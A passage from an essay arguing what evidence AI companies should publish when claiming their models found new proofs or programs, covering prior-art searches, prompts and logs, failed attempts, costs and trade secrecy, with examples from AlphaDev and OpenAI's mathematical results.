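| The end date of the training data, and everything the system could look up | Recall or copying that looks like discovery |
| Prompts and logs | An idea, target or hint that came from a person |
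| All attempts, with their costs | A lucky result, or an exaggerated claim about what the system can do |
| The baselines, and the reasons for choosing them | An improvement that exists only because the older program was poor |
| The program and its evaluator, in a form that others can run | A faulty score, or a program that works only on the developer's tests |

For AlphaDev's sort3, a suitably limited claim might read: "On x86, this program sorts three values with 17 instructions, including loads and stores. No program that uses only copies, comparisons and conditional moves is shorter. We found no earlier program that leaves out this copy." Neri's shorter programs would not have refuted this claim, because they use other instructions.

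The record of searches should name the closest earlier document and the element of the program that the document lacks, much as a patent examiner would. Readers learn little from "We found nothing" on its own, because even searches designed to find copies can miss many of them. Specialists are also more useful if the company asks them to refute the claim, and the obvious ones to ask are the researchers who wrote the closest papers. For OpenAI's August results, these would have included Miller and Thom, who could have pointed out before the announcement which ideas came from their papers.

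The training data may include material that no search can find. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested the model behind the Navier–Stokes solution may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute from the proof alone, so the company would have to disclose whether the system had access to private conversations or files, in training or while it worked.

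Prompts matter for a similar reason. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks such claims should count as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. That is reasonable for claims about what the model can do by itself, but it has less bearing on whether the theorems are new.

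Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families correspond to about 9 percent. But a family isn't the same thing as a problem, and the company released only results it considered significant enough, so the true success rate could be quite different. This is still more information than OpenAI gave in August, when Willison (2026) noticed that it reported the cost of its ten solutions (less than $2,000 each) but not how many problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

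### Cost and trade secrets

The obvious objection is that providing all this evidence takes too much money and work. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. A specialist who spent only one day looking for prior work on each of the 372 families would need about a year and a half of working days. Formal proofs can also be very long. The proof about unit distances takes 18 pages in ordinary language, but according to Epoch AI its Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the 18-page proof could cite.

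Some items on the list take little work, however, because a company already has the prompts, the logs, the training dates and a record of its attempts, and mostly has to organise and publish them. Searches and specialists are expensive, but how much of either is needed can depend on the claim. Someone who posts a useful program without calling it new doesn't need to search, while a company that announces the first improvement in 56 years should search thoroughly and ask several specialists. A model can do a first search, as GPT-5 did for the Erdős problems, and people can then concentrate on the results that the company wants to advertise. If the company skips this work, the people who check the announcement have to do it. AGMAI therefore asks companies to pay for part of what outsiders need to do after a release.

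Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A company may not want competitors to see its prompts or learn how it trained a model. Under patent law, inventors get a temporary monopoly in exchange for describing the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. A company that keeps its program secret can still benefit from using it, but it can't expect others to accept that the program is new. It could let an independent specialist examine the program under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion. This would be better than nothing, though readers would have to trust one person's search.

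How much secrecy weakens a claim of novelty depends on what the company withholds. If it publishes the program but not the model, anyone can still search for prior work and test the claim that nobody had published the program before, just as they could for any other program. But without the training data, prompts and logs, outsiders can hardly tell whether the system found the program or recalled it. If the company withholds the result itself, outsiders can't investigate either question. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe fundamental forces. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it. Until they do, nobody else can compare its ideas with earlier work.
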